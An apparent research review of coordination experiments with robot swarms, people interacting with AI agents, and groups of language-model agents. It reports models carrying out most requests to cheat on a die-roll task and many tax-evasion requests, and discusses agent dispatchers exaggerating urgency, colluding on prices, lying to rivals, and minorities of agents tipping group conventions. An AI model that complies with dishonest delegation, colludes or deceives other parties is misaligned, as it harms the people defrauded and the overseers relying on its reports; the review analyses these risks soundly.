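Priority alignment, the share of the most urgent carriers that were also among the first delivered, unsurprisingly rose once the robots took urgency into account. The more useful result is that doing so with α = 0.7 barely changed the number of deliveries. The longest delays also seemed to get shorter, but with only 15 to 17 runs per setting, that may have been chance.

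The simulation was misleading about how much weight to give urgency. Its priority alignment was highest at α = 9, while the real robots did best at 0.7. Alboraei and colleagues suspect that strong weighting sent several robots to the same urgent carriers, causing congestion that their simulator didn't fully represent. Something similar could explain why the best-informed swarm in Lee and colleagues' experiment wasn't the most efficient, but that is a guess. In the simulation, prioritizing urgent items also made less urgent ones wait longer and raised the mean delay.

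Further simulations give only limited support to Alboraei and colleagues' conclusion that the drop in deliveries disappears as the swarm grows. In the largest test, the comparison group, which used the simpler method, made 840 deliveries in 21 runs with 40 carriers each, so it delivered every carrier in every run. Because the group had time to finish everything, the test can't reveal much about lost speed.

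Of the robot experiments described here, this one isolates the effect of a shared state most clearly, although the robots received that state from the carriers rather than from each other. In both groups, the tags also showed which carriers another robot had already collected, so the experiment measures the value of one extra piece of information, not of sharing as a whole.

### Agreeing on a map without a central computer

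In *Distributed Spatial Awareness for Robot Swarms*, Jones and Hauert (2024) studied EMERGE's warehouse problem in simulation. Their robots can sense and message each other only within half a metre, and each robot's initial position estimate places it at the centre of the swarm. When two robots meet, they combine their position estimates with the measured distance between them. As the robots move and meet others, their separate maps converge on a shared one.

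The robots give more weight to more precise estimates. If a robot estimates that it is 10.0 metres along a wall, with an uncertainty of 0.4 metres, and a neighbour sends it an estimate of 10.6 metres, with an uncertainty of 0.2 metres, the second estimate gets four times the weight, because the weight is one divided by the square of the uncertainty. The combined estimate is 10.48 metres, with an uncertainty of 0.18 metres. Jones and Hauert's method, Gaussian belief propagation, combines estimates this way across a whole network of measurements by passing messages between neighbours.

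In a 25-square-metre arena, the maps converged in less than a minute. Each robot exchanged only a few hundred bytes per second, which even cheap hardware can handle.

A robot can't tell directly when the whole swarm agrees, because only the simulator has access to every map. Jones and Hauert's robots therefore wait three times as long as it took them to meet half of the others. This was long enough in over 95% of the 2,886 simulations that converged. In the rest of the 4,200 simulations, the robots either didn't fit into the arena or failed to agree within 1,000 seconds. A robot in a swarm that never converges could follow the rule and still rely on a wrong map.

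The robots also shared where they had last seen each carrier. Jones and Hauert compared robots that wandered at random with robots that headed for whichever carrier they had the oldest information about. With ten robots and ten slowly moving carriers, the second method reduced the error in the carriers' estimated positions by 38%. Robots in both groups shared their sightings, so the 38% measures the benefit of using shared information to decide where to look. It doesn't show how much sharing itself reduced the error.

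In another simulation, 150 robots used the shared map to arrange themselves into circles and lines, taking about 40 seconds for each shape. This was a demonstration with no comparison group.

The rule for sharing sightings could also spread errors. Robots replace an older sighting with a newer one even if the newer one is less precise, because the carrier may have moved. The simulated sensors were noisy but worked properly. A robot with a broken camera could keep overwriting good information throughout the swarm.

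### Demonstrations with robot arms and soft robots

The evidence for EMERGE's other robots is weaker. CORDIS reports practical demonstrations up to March 2025 in manipulation by collaborative robots, warehouse logistics and the control of soft robots. It describes what the project built but gives no performance figures, so it doesn't show whether sharing improved the robots' performance.

Even a successful demonstration might provide little evidence about sharing. The shelf-filling robots exchange nothing directly, and the squid-like robot's tentacles, each with some intelligence of its own, were meant to exchange little or no explicit information while learning to swim together. Success in either case would instead be evidence that machines can coordinate by sensing each other or their surroundings.

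Robots can coordinate with very little information. Science of Intelligence's *SCIoI's David Mezey's work on the front page* describes real robots that move as a group by adjusting their speed and direction to how much of their field of view is occupied, and where. They avoid collisions and stay together without satellite positioning or knowing where the walls are. For many tasks, then, robots that share information are most fairly compared with robots that can still see one another, rather than with isolated robots.

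### The same abilities, used on people

Robot swarms can track people as well as carriers. In *Collective perception for tracking people with a robot swarm*, Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos and colleagues (2024) gave simulated robots photographs from real offices and measured how long a robot took to detect that a person had moved and pass this on to the others. They call the experiment preliminary and consider the approach promising for monitoring changing environments. Faster sharing would also mean that more robots have an office worker's location.

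Some uses need less personal detail. In *Gaussian Processes for Modelling Spatial Fields with Robot Swarms*, Legarda Herranz, Francesca and Birattari (2026) developed a method for robots to combine local measurements into one map without an external positioning system, and showed how it could estimate crowd flow during an evacuation. The flow alone is enough to find a congested exit, so the robots wouldn't need to share who is in the crowd.

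### Whether sharing makes a swarm easier to monitor

Sharing more information can make an operator's job harder. Kelly, Soorati and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs of Dynamic Control Structure in Human-swarm Systems*, warn that decentralised swarms send their operators so much data that it causes cognitive overload. They designed a hybrid that combines decentralised control with elements of a hierarchy. On an environmental monitoring task, it outperformed a centralised system by 19.2% and reduced messages to the operator by 23.1%. This is evidence for organising communication well, but fewer messages don't guarantee that the operator understands the swarm better, since one of the missing messages might have been important.

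*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) lists six kinds of information that an operator needs when 20 simulated robots search for a target among hazards: the location of the robots and target, the robots' motion, progress over time, the state of moving obstacles, and which robots are lost or trapped. An experimenter could directly test what operators know by questioning them on all six, with and without a shared summary from the robots.

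CORDIS's *Novel fault-detection technology for environmental monitoring by robot teams* describes an earlier EU project whose software learned to distinguish normal from abnormal behaviour while the robots worked. It detected faults within three minutes in over 90% of the cases tested. This result is encouraging for supervision, but the figure doesn't measure how much sharing contributed.

Finding a fault also matters only if someone can decide what to do about it. *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) proposes measures of robustness and fault tolerance that can help. If Alder's forty robots normally deliver 400 parcels and wheel faults in four robots reduce this to 370, performance has fallen by 7.5%. That is less than the faulty robots' 10% share of the fleet, so the fleet counts as robust. But if the other thirty-six could deliver 380 parcels alone, the faulty four are getting in the way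 and the fleet isn't fault tolerant. The controller should then take them off the streets. Alder could repeat the test with fault reports switched off to find out whether sharing them makes any difference.

EMERGE developed tools for monitoring awareness in swarms, but CORDIS's account of them includes no test with human supervisors. Alboraei and colleagues' tags show each carrier's urgency on a small screen, so staff can read and change it. This is a sensible way to make a shared state visible, but the experiment measured deliveries, not whether staff understood the swarm better. The claim that sharing makes swarms easier to monitor is therefore plausible but mostly unproven.

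### What carries over to language-model agents

Experiments with small robots are most useful for studying effects that depend on how a group is arranged. If several robots crowd around the same urgent carrier, shopping agents may also all rush to book the same free delivery slot. Researchers can study both robots and shopping agents by changing one shared state and keeping everything else the same.

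But the robots in these warehouse experiments don't belong to competing owners, and their messages follow a fixed format. Alboraei and colleagues' tag sends six bytes, which hold little more than the carrier's urgency, status, destination and identity. A dispatcher that runs on a language model can write anything in a message, including a threat, a customer's address or a proposal to fix prices.

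The dispatcher may also have a reason to lie. The experimenters assigned the urgency values, so nobody gained by exaggerating them. If Alder and Rowan shared a warehouse, each would be tempted to mark every parcel 9. If both did, the formula would rank the carriers by distance alone, and sharing urgency would no longer help.

A comparison group that doesn't share information is also harder to create with language-model agents than with robots. A robot whose program ignores urgency has no other way to act on it, but a language-model dispatcher could infer urgency from a pharmacy's address or find it in a shared folder. An experimenter would have to check that the comparison group lacks the information before comparing the two groups.

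## Experiments on how people treat and judge groups of artificial agents

How well Alder's and Rowan's robots do their job also depends on people, who decide whether to give way to a robot, believe its reports or blame it for an accident. EMERGE ran experiments on such questions with more than 3,000 participants in total, according to CORDIS, which does not list the individual studies. It does include one of the experiments below, on blame, among the project's publications. Ophelia Deroy of EMERGE also co-wrote two studies of exploitation, but the first was published in 2021, before the project began, and the data for the second date from the same year.

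Most of this research puts one person with one machine. The experiments with several agents are mainly about advice and opinion.

### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues had nearly 2,000 people play economic games in nine experiments. In the Trust game, the first player can stop the game, which gives both players 30 points, or cooperate and let the second player decide. The second player can then choose 70 points each, or 100 for herself and nothing for the first player. Each point was worth two US cents, so the second player earned an extra 60 cents by betraying the first. Cooperating earns the first player more on average than stopping only if the chance of a fair response is above 30/70, or about 43%.

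Participants knew whether their partner was a person or an AI, and the AI cooperated as often as people did in the same role. Among second players, who knew their partner had cooperated, 75% were fair to a person but only 34% to an AI. Distrust doesn't explain the gap, because 79% had expected a human partner to cooperate and 83% had expected an AI to.

| Game | Temptation to defect | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
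|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 100 points instead of 70, at the expense of a partner who has cooperated | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defecting pays more whatever the partner does | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | Defecting pays more, but only if the partner cooperates | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | None if the partner cooperates, since defecting would halve one's own points | 86% | 80% |
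| Reciprocity, last move | Taking everything from a partner who took a risk to be kind | 43% | 22% |

In the Stag Hunt, a player could beat a cooperative AI only by giving up points. The small difference in this game was not statistically significant, so people seem to exploit machines for gain rather than for the pleasure of winning. After the Reciprocity game, people who had exploited an AI felt less guilty than those who had exploited a person.

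Karpus and colleagues warn that machines which learn from such encounters may become less cooperative too. A first player who cooperates with people like these earns an average of 0.75 × 70 ≈ 53 points if they take her for a person, but an AI earns only 0.34 × 70 ≈ 24. The AI would therefore do better by stopping, which earns 30. Similarly, a delivery robot that always gives way on a pavement may face pedestrians and cyclists who never do, which would make its deliveries late.

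Taking points from software may be reasonable if nobody loses by it. In a repeat of the Trust game, Karpus and colleagues told half the participants that the AI earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it. They leave it to later work to test machines whose losses clearly matter to a particular person. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* comes a little closer to that test. Its participants treated a language model about equally well whether another player had chosen to let it decide or it had taken over at random, so the choice to delegate did not itself make people less generous.

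### A smaller gap in Japan

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites a survey of more than 90 experiments in which people tended to act more selfishly when computer players were present. But most experiments on games like these took place in Western countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) therefore repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 Americans who had played the same games earlier (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*).

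Among second players in the Trust game, 66% of the Japanese participants were fair to a person and 56% to an AI. Across the two games, 69% cooperated with a person and 61% with an AI. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.42 to 1.22, includes both no difference and a substantial one, so Karpus and colleagues go too far in describing exploitation of machines as absent in Japan. There is stronger evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States. Japanese participants who exploited an AI also reported more guilt than Americans did, at 2.5 compared with 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6.

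With 56% of second players responding fairly, an AI that cooperates earns 39 points on average, so cooperation is still worthwhile. Whether courtesy helps or hurts a robot might therefore depend on the country.

### Sharing blame with a warning system

In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 746 people read about a driver whose car had an AI warning system. The system was either on or off, and the car either crashed or didn't. They then rated, from −100 to 100, how far they agreed that the driver was responsible and that the AI was responsible. The table shows how the average rating changed when the system was on. Cohen's d gives the size of the change in standard deviations.

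| Outcome | Driver's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Down 28 points (d = 0.54) | Up 47 points (d = 0.95) |
| No crash | Down 43 points (d = 0.95) | Up 137 points (d = 3.49) |

Participants gave the AI much more credit for a safe outcome than blame for a crash. After a crash, they held the driver 68 points more responsible than the AI. It made no difference whether the AI spoke or vibrated the steering wheel, and most participants described it as a tool.

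In a follow-up, 194 people read the crash story without the AI label. The warning system's rating didn't rise when the system was on, and Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with AI but not with ordinary tools. This is convincing for the machine's share but less so for the driver's, because the driver's rating still fell by 17 points on average (95% confidence interval 6 to 29), although the change was not significant in the main statistical model. People might also judge a driver somewhat more leniently when an ordinary alarm is on.

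People's sense of their own responsibility can also change. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* describes an experiment in which participants felt less control and less responsibility with a virtual partner than alone. However, the delay between their action and its result seemed shorter to them with the partner, which psychologists take as an indirect sign of a stronger sense of agency. If one of Alder's controllers says she feels less responsible when the dispatcher is running, the firm should take that seriously, but it can't infer from this alone that she will be less careful.

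None of these results settles whether blaming a machine is ever appropriate, which is what the philosophers who argue about responsibility gaps disagree on.

### Asking a machine to cheat

A person can also use a machine to do something dishonest without explicitly asking for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in 13 experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In the first experiments, participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. Reporting honestly earned them 35 cents, and falsely reporting ten sixes earned them 60.

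When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they had to give a machine an exact rule for each number, and about 50% when they trained it by picking one of three sets of examples. When they just set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", leaving the details to the machine, only about 15% were honest. In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate, and the results were very similar among those who did.

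In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter of the instructions for the die task asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those written for people and those written for machines. The models, however, complied more often than people did. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. On a tax-evasion task, the models complied less often, about 60% of the time overall. Human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests across the two tasks, although refusing cost them money. An explicit ban at the end of the user's message was the most effective safeguard.

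All four models are now old, so current ones may behave differently. The finding about the dial doesn't depend on them, because those experiments used simple algorithms. That finding is also more worrying for the two fleets. A manager at Alder who would never tell the dispatcher to fix prices with Rowan might happily set it a profit target and ask no questions. Rowan's manager could do the same, and a cartel could form without either of them asking for one. But Köbis and colleagues point out that their tasks didn't include collusion or teams of agents, so this is an extrapolation.

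Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, describes an experiment in which groups did better when members delegated to artificial agents, because people picked agents that served the group over ones that served the individual. VUB's *How artificial delegates can help us act more socially* describes a later experiment in which people who delegated contributed more to the common good, but this didn't automatically improve the outcome. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast with the die-roll results. In the group experiments everyone stood to lose if the group failed, whereas a false six cost no other participant anything.

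### When several agents agree

In Solomon Asch's experiments, people went along with a group's obviously wrong answer in 37% of trials on average. Attempts to repeat this with robots have had mixed results. According to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), one study found no significant conformity, another found significant conformity, and a third found that children conformed but adults tended to resist.

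People may be more willing to follow machines when the answer is uncertain. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people make 50 predictions each, with advice from one, three or five AIs. The AIs were simple programs that were each right 70% of the time, and a language model put their reasons into words. Participants answered before the advice and again after it. The table shows how often those with five advisers gave up their own answer when most of the advisers disagreed with it.

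| Prediction | All five agree | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Does this speed-dater want a second meeting? | 65% | 42% | 28% |

Switching was often sensible, since a unanimous panel was usually right, but unanimity also led people to abandon correct answers. With three advisers on the income task, people who were initially right kept their answer only 21% of the time when all three advisers were wrong, compared with 60% when one adviser agreed with them. Three advisers improved accuracy over one on two of the three tasks, but five did not improve it significantly over one. Giving the advisers faces, names and a chatty tone made no difference to how much people relied on them.

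Tsuchiya and Baba deliberately chose programs that differed, so agreement among them was better evidence than agreement among five copies of one model would be. It would help a controller at Alder to know whether any robot disagrees and which robots run on the same software.

Agreement among agents can also influence people's opinions on questions with no correct answer. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. All three groups heard the same arguments, so only the number of agents differed. When the agents disagreed with the participant, people who talked to three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who talked to one moved 0.16 points away. The difference of about 0.7 standard deviations is fairly large, but each group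 had about thirty people.

The effect did not grow with five agents, and more participants in that group rejected the agents' arguments. There was no significant difference on self-driving cars. Participants reported more pressure to agree when they faced several agents, even though they knew none of the agents was human.

### People in a mixed group

In those experiments, the agents gave people advice or arguments. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead put people and language-model agents in the same group. In each of 40 rounds, every member described the same abstract figure, then saw a random partner's description and a score for how similar it was to their own. Chen and colleagues measured consensus by how close in meaning the final descriptions were.

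- When agents made up an eighth of the group, consensus was 8% stronger than among people alone.
- With a third or a half, it was 23% and 14.5% weaker, because neither side fully adapted to the other.
- With three quarters, it was strong again, but people had largely adopted the agents' way of describing the figure.

The content of the descriptions also varied with the number of agents. In groups with few agents, 80% of the final descriptions used comparisons to animals or objects, through words such as "rabbit" and "sit". In groups dominated by agents, 5% did, and people wrote about triangles and squares instead. Chen and colleagues found that participants at first resisted wording from partners they took to be AI, but adopted it as it became the norm.

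The agents could have this effect without conspiring. They ran on one model, so they began with similar descriptions, and they changed them less than people did. When Chen and colleagues used a smaller model in the groups that were one third agents, consensus recovered to about the level of the groups with few agents, so the percentages can't be used as general thresholds. Agents from several developers might start further apart and have less influence, but that remains to be tested.

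### From one machine to a fleet

The exploitation experiments are the hardest to extend to a fleet, because sharing information could either reduce or increase exploitation. Each player in the Trust game met a partner once, and the AI could not warn other machines. If Alder's robots shared records of which cyclists had forced them off the pavement, cyclists would have a reason to behave better, but the records would be a privacy hazard. Without them, people who learn that one robot always gives way may conclude that all eighty do, and exploitation could spread.

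The results on blame suggest only that people may hold an AI partly responsible even if they regard it as a tool. They don't show how people would assign blame if Alder's AI passed a false report to Rowan's and a Rowan robot hit someone. People might divide the same amount of blame between the two machines, or they might blame each machine as much as they would have blamed one alone and blame the human controllers less. Researchers could test this with fairly little effort by adding a second AI to Longin and colleagues' story and varying whether the two AIs had exchanged information.

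The studies of advice involve several agents, but not collaborative awareness. Tsuchiya and Baba's programs worked separately, and the agents in Song and colleagues' experiment took turns presenting prepared arguments. These two studies are evidence about how hearing from several agents affects people. Chen and colleagues' agents, which adjusted to what their partners wrote, come closest to the kind of group people might meet in practice.

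### Small stakes and imagined accidents

These experiments may not predict what people do when more is at stake. This concern applies most strongly to Longin and colleagues' ratings. Participants moved a slider after reading about a crash, and their answers had no consequences for them. An injured pedestrian has to decide whom to sue, and a court hears evidence from both sides. The participants' willingness to blame an AI may disappear once they need compensation from someone who can pay.

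This objection is weaker against the die-roll task. Köbis and colleagues cite research in which cheating on this task predicted fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices, and behaviour in the tax task has also matched real behaviour. This evidence supports using the tasks to measure dishonesty, but it doesn't show that a manager with a career to lose would set the dial as carelessly as someone who stands to gain 25 cents.

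It isn't clear whether larger stakes would increase or reduce exploitation in the economic games. More money makes exploitation more tempting, but people may hesitate if they can see that somebody will go without medicine. Karpus and colleagues accept that research outside such games is needed. The difference between how people treat a person and a machine in the same situation is more likely to hold outside the games than any particular percentage. Alder could test this on the street by counting how often pedestrians make room for one of its robots and for a human courier with a trolley at the same narrow spot.

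## Experiments on joint work by language-model agents

The experiments on people show how people respond to groups of agents, but not whether agents accomplish more together than separately. Anthropic tested this in its August 2026 study, *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, using only its own Claude models. (The study also covers price-setting and agents with rival goals, where the agents had reasons to collude or fight.) Other researchers have run similar tests with other companies' models.

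### Searching for security flaws

Anthropic gave 45 agents a virtual machine each and a shared forum. It instructed them all identically to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic also had agents search in parallel without contact and told them which parts of the code to search. The figures below are for the model Mythos Preview. Tokens are the word fragments a model produces.

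| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | About 102,000 | About 310,000 |
| Tokens per flaw in the core code | About 203,000 | About 310,000 |

Coordination seems to have cut the tokens used per flaw found by two thirds, but much of that advantage disappears if only the core code counts. The independent agents had to stay in the core directories, and about half of the 266 flaws were outside them. In the last row, the coordinating agents still use somewhat fewer tokens per flaw, even though their total includes tokens they spent outside the core code. But 21 flaws are too few for a precise comparison, and Anthropic calls the two methods comparable.

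The experiment changed two things at once, because the coordinating agents could both communicate and choose where to look. A third group that could choose where to look but could not communicate would have shown how much each contributed.

The coordinating agents found 133 flaws in the core code, including 12 of the 21 that the independent agents found. Anthropic concludes from the small overlap that the methods are largely complementary, but adding the independent search to the coordinated one would contribute only nine more flaws. The method for estimating how many animals a survey has missed suggests that the core code contains about 133 × 21 / 12 ≈ 233 flaws, so both searches probably missed many.

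The coordinating agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects this kind of coordination to beat uncoordinated search in future, which is plausible, but this experiment doesn't establish it. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since a coordinating group running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

### Building a game together

An agent that misses a security flaw doesn't spoil the other agents' work. To test agents that depend on each other, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. It measured how much the agents worked on each other's files and what share of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that takes effect only when someone merges it into the main version.

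| Model | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, with a steep fall as groups grew | Agents changed the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very little, because agents kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Higher than for the other models that merged most of their work |

With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them.

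The measure of code sharing gives more weight to files that an agent mostly wrote itself, so an agent can't raise its score much by making tiny edits to many files. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 30% of another, and other agents wrote the remaining 10% and 70%. The agent's score is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.25.

Low sharing isn't necessarily a failure, since human programmers also divide up files to stay out of each other's way. The quality of the games is better evidence of how well the agents worked together, and the games were bad with every model. They ran at speeds unsuited to people, and their interfaces were incomprehensible. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

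*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test. It gave two agents different features to add to the same program and checked whether the combined code passed the tests for both features. Across 652 tasks, agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent that did both jobs.

The agents in CooperBench could message each other at any time. Messages reduced conflicts between their changes but didn't raise the success rate. Agents sent vague or late messages, broke promises and misjudged what their partners were doing, though they occasionally divided the work or negotiated successfully. Both models are now old, and the improvement between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 suggests that newer ones would do better.

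Counting merged changes can also hide failures. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) measures cases where two agents' changes merge without a text conflict, but the program breaks because the agents relied on outdated information. For example, one agent might change a function to return metres while the other writes code that still expects kilometres.

### When every agent has the same idea

When Anthropic started 30 agents on the game at the same time, 18 of them created a branch (a separate working copy of the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Several agents in a writing workshop independently called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Matching choices are harmless in story titles, but they cause trouble when agents compete for something scarce.

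In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Each agent was trying to get its own jobs done, but their combined requests flooded the queue.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules. This may help, but when Anthropic asked a group of agents to make something impressive, communication didn't prevent them from duplicating work. More than half built either a ray tracer, which simulates light, or a self-hosting compiler, which can translate its own source code. Agents on similar projects also ran into similar failures. For a crowded queue, having each agent wait a random time before retrying would be simpler than a forum.

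These agents ran on the same model with much the same instructions, and Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more. That expectation is less reassuring for Alder and Rowan, whose dispatchers might run on the same model and do almost identical jobs.

### A source that lies

Shared information is useful only if agents can tell when to trust it. Anthropic had one agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. The reports partly overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Anthropic did not warn the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the agent could discover the lies by comparing reports.

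As the scout lied more often, routing accuracy stayed near 85% with Mythos 5 but fell to about 62% with Sonnet models. Newer models generally came closer to the best possible performance. But these scouts couldn't adapt or support each other's lies. To keep Alder out of a street, Rowan's dispatcher could adapt by reporting a false closure only when no Alder robot was near enough to check.

### Facts that only one member holds

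Psychologists use the term "hidden profile" for a task where the facts everyone knows favour a wrong choice, while facts held by individual members reveal the right one. In such a task, ignoring one good report often leads the group to the wrong choice. Making agents more suspicious in general would therefore improve their performance on the lying-source test, where the mistake is to trust one bad report, but worsen it on hidden profiles.

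Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options in situations such as hiring or buying property. With Mythos 5, a majority voted for the right option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. Single agents that had all the facts were almost always right. Since a coin toss would be right half the time, the shared facts must have misled most groups, and discussion didn't correct the error.

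In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) found the same problem with 15 models from other companies. Across 65 tasks, groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts.

In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All of them know that West City has hotels, East Town has shelter and volunteers, and North Hill has only a school without privacy. Each agent also knows one thing that the others don't:

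1. The river is just below the bridge to West City.
2. A dam upstream is about to release water.
3. A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
4. A massive fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts suggest that the bridge will flood, and the last two suggest that the tunnel is impassable, which leaves North Hill. No fact seems decisive by itself, so an agent may not realise that it needs to mention what it knows.

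Li and colleagues tried several remedies on 18 tasks.

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| Another agent summarised what they had said | 24% | 71% |
| Each shared one or two facts and an objection to the leading option, then they decided | 80% | 73% |
| Each had to disclose everything at the start | 93% | 98% |

The last row shows that the agents could combine the facts once they had them. They mainly failed to bring up information that others might not know. Instructions alone helped less. In a separate test on three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised accuracy to only 47%. Adding more agents didn't help. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points with three agents but by less than one point with seven, although most group sizes were tested on only a handful of tasks.

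Complete disclosure worked best, but in practice it could mean revealing every customer's address. The third method is more promising for rival firms because the agents share only one or two facts per round. It takes just two such rounds and a final decision, and the gain is large.

People struggle with these tasks too. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which human groups spent much more time on facts they had in common than on facts only one member knew.

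### How agents settle on a convention

Agents can also coordinate without pooling facts. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this with the naming game. Two agents, drawn at random from a group of 24, each choose one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees only its own last five encounters, and its instructions don't mention a wider population. With three of the four models tested, all the agents were using the same letter by about round 15.

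Agents settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. For example, in a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter, too close to half to count as a bias. By the third encounter, they chose it 56.3% of the time.

This happened because agents responded differently to equivalent histories. An agent that had played M when its partner played Q, and then Q when its partner played M, chose M next in 85% of cases. With the letters swapped, it chose Q in only 45% of cases. This asymmetry put M ahead, and more agents then encountered M in successful matches.

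Later experiments used socially significant words instead of letters. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that groups running on Qwen and Phi models settled on "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", although the individual agents' preferences had been nearly identical. Above a certain size, which varied with the model and the words, a group that reached consensus always chose the same word. An assessor who tested only one agent or a small group could therefore miss a large group's bias.

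Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce a known result. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that every model they queried described the game as one against a single partner. If agents stuck with the first letter that worked, different pairs would settle on different letters and the population wouldn't agree on one. This is a good argument against a memorised outcome, but the models may still have learned from training data how to play each encounter. The source of the strategy matters less to a firm whose agents have adopted a harmful convention, since the convention is harmful either way.

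Independent work supports the basic result but shows that agreement isn't guaranteed. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) also reports consensus among 24 GPT-4o agents. According to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), another team observed consensus only below a critical group size that depended on the model.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran the game 432 times on networks of 16 Gemini agents, each with three neighbours. More competing conventions survived in centralised networks than in decentralised ones. Giving agents a longer memory doesn't necessarily help them agree, since it made centralised networks settle faster into their fragmented state and slowed down decentralised ones.

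### How a few agents can overturn a convention

Once a group has a convention, a minority that always uses an alternative can sometimes convert everyone else. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that the minority had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population, depending on the model and the conventions. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly large difference within populations of a single model, DeepSeek, where a 3% minority was enough to replace one convention with another but reversing the change took more than 63%.

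The pavement convention has a similar asymmetry. With the payoffs used earlier, more than 60% of robots would have to insist on the kerb to overturn a shopfront convention, but just over 40% insisting on the shopfront side could overturn a kerb convention.

An attacker may also be able to move a group through an intermediate convention. If moving the group directly from A to B takes 50% of its members, but A to C and C to B take 20% each, the same 20% can do it in two steps. But fewer than 10% of the routes with one intermediate convention took a smaller total share of agents than the direct route.

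The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention also depends on their position in the network. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 10,000 agents, a few of which had many connections. The median share needed was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when their positions were random, and 35% when they held the least-connected ones. A security team should therefore know which agents communicate with which, and protect the best-connected ones first.

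The large simulations used stored probabilities for a model's responses to each history, because calling a live model millions of times would cost too much. Their results closely matched those of smaller live experiments. A bigger limitation is that the agents had nothing at stake except matching each other. A dispatching agent that loses deliveries whenever it follows a convention might behave quite differently.

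### Whether a group does more than its members

Agents that reach the same answer may be coordinating or just behaving alike. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried to tell these apart with a guessing game. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses or the size of the group, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten chose the same number, the total would be a multiple of ten, so they can reach a target such as 305 only if some choose different numbers.

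Riedl's measure is based on splitting up information. Riedl and Rosas (2026) distinguish three kinds of information in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. A gate controlled by two agents can illustrate them. Each agent chooses 0 or 1, usually at random.

- If the gate opens whenever the first agent chooses 1, only that agent's choice predicts the outcome. The information is unique to it.
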